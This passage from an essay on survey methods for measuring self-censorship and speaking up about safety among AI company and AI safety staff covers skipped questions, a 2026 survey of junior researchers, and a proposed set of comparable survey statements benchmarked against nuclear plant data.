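- **Count skipped questions.** If 5 per cent of respondents skip a question about leaders' competence and 25 per cent skip one about retaliation, the gap suggests caution. The nuclear survey let people answer that they did not know or had no opportunity to observe. Adding "prefer not to say" would separate caution from ignorance.
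- **Have an outsider repeat the company's questions.** Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees may tell outside reviewers about problems they have not shared with senior management. A gap between the two surveys could reflect fear of the employer, or just different people answering.

The worst-case range also applies to skipped questions. If 25 of 100 respondents skip the retaliation question and 45 of the other 75 feel safe, the published figure is 60 per cent, but the true figure could be as low as 45.

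### A call to junior safety researchers

In 2026 the Institute for Classical Dialogue, an independent organisation, invited interns, junior researchers and people with less than five years' experience in AI safety to report self-censorship in a four-minute survey. It sought staff at organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research. These are mostly nonprofits and outside evaluators, so the survey would describe people who check frontier companies rather than the companies' own staff. The institute has apparently published no results.

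The survey's hypothesis is that prestige silences people. A junior researcher may sit opposite someone whose papers they studied at university and hold back a question for fear of looking naive. That is plausible, since inexperience or low rank was the most common factor in staying silent among Milliken and colleagues' interviewees. But the invitation stated what the institute expected to find, which may have attracted people who agreed. The survey also left out senior staff, so it can't show whether juniors censor themselves more than seniors do.

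### A short set of comparable questions

Comparison requires every organisation to use the same wording. A survey could start with Edmondson's seven statements, which are all public, and add these:

| Statement or question | What it measures | Possible comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Our leaders have the expertise to judge whether a model is safe to release. | Competence | Other AI companies |
| Our leaders would accept a large commercial loss to protect the public. | Good intentions | Other AI companies |
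| At this company, safety takes priority over release dates. | Integrity | Nuclear plants, with "production goals" in place of release dates |
| If I reported a serious safety concern internally, someone would investigate it properly. | Whether the channel works | Other AI companies |
| When I make a mistake, I am not afraid to report it to my supervisor. | Safety in speaking to a manager | Nuclear plants |
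| I could tell senior leaders that a release was unsafe without harming my career. | Safety in speaking to executives | Other AI companies |
| In the past 12 months, have you had a concern that your company's work could harm people? If so, what did you do? | Actual silence | UK tech workers in 2019, roughly |

Respondents who did nothing about a concern would then choose from the reasons Milliken and colleagues found, plus loyalty to the project and the risk of losing equity.

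The set of survey statements leaves out "It is my responsibility to raise safety concerns". Nuclear workers rated similar statements 6.54 out of 7 on average, and their answers predicted little because almost everyone believes they have a strong sense of duty.

The comparison with the nuclear industry would be approximate because Morrow and colleagues published averages for groups of statements but only one example statement from each group. A strict comparison would need the full questionnaire from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry body that owns the data.

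Detecting a half-point difference between two companies would take about 64 randomly chosen respondents from each, if their answers varied as much as the nuclear workers' did. For this comparison, the only background information respondents would need to give is their employer's name.
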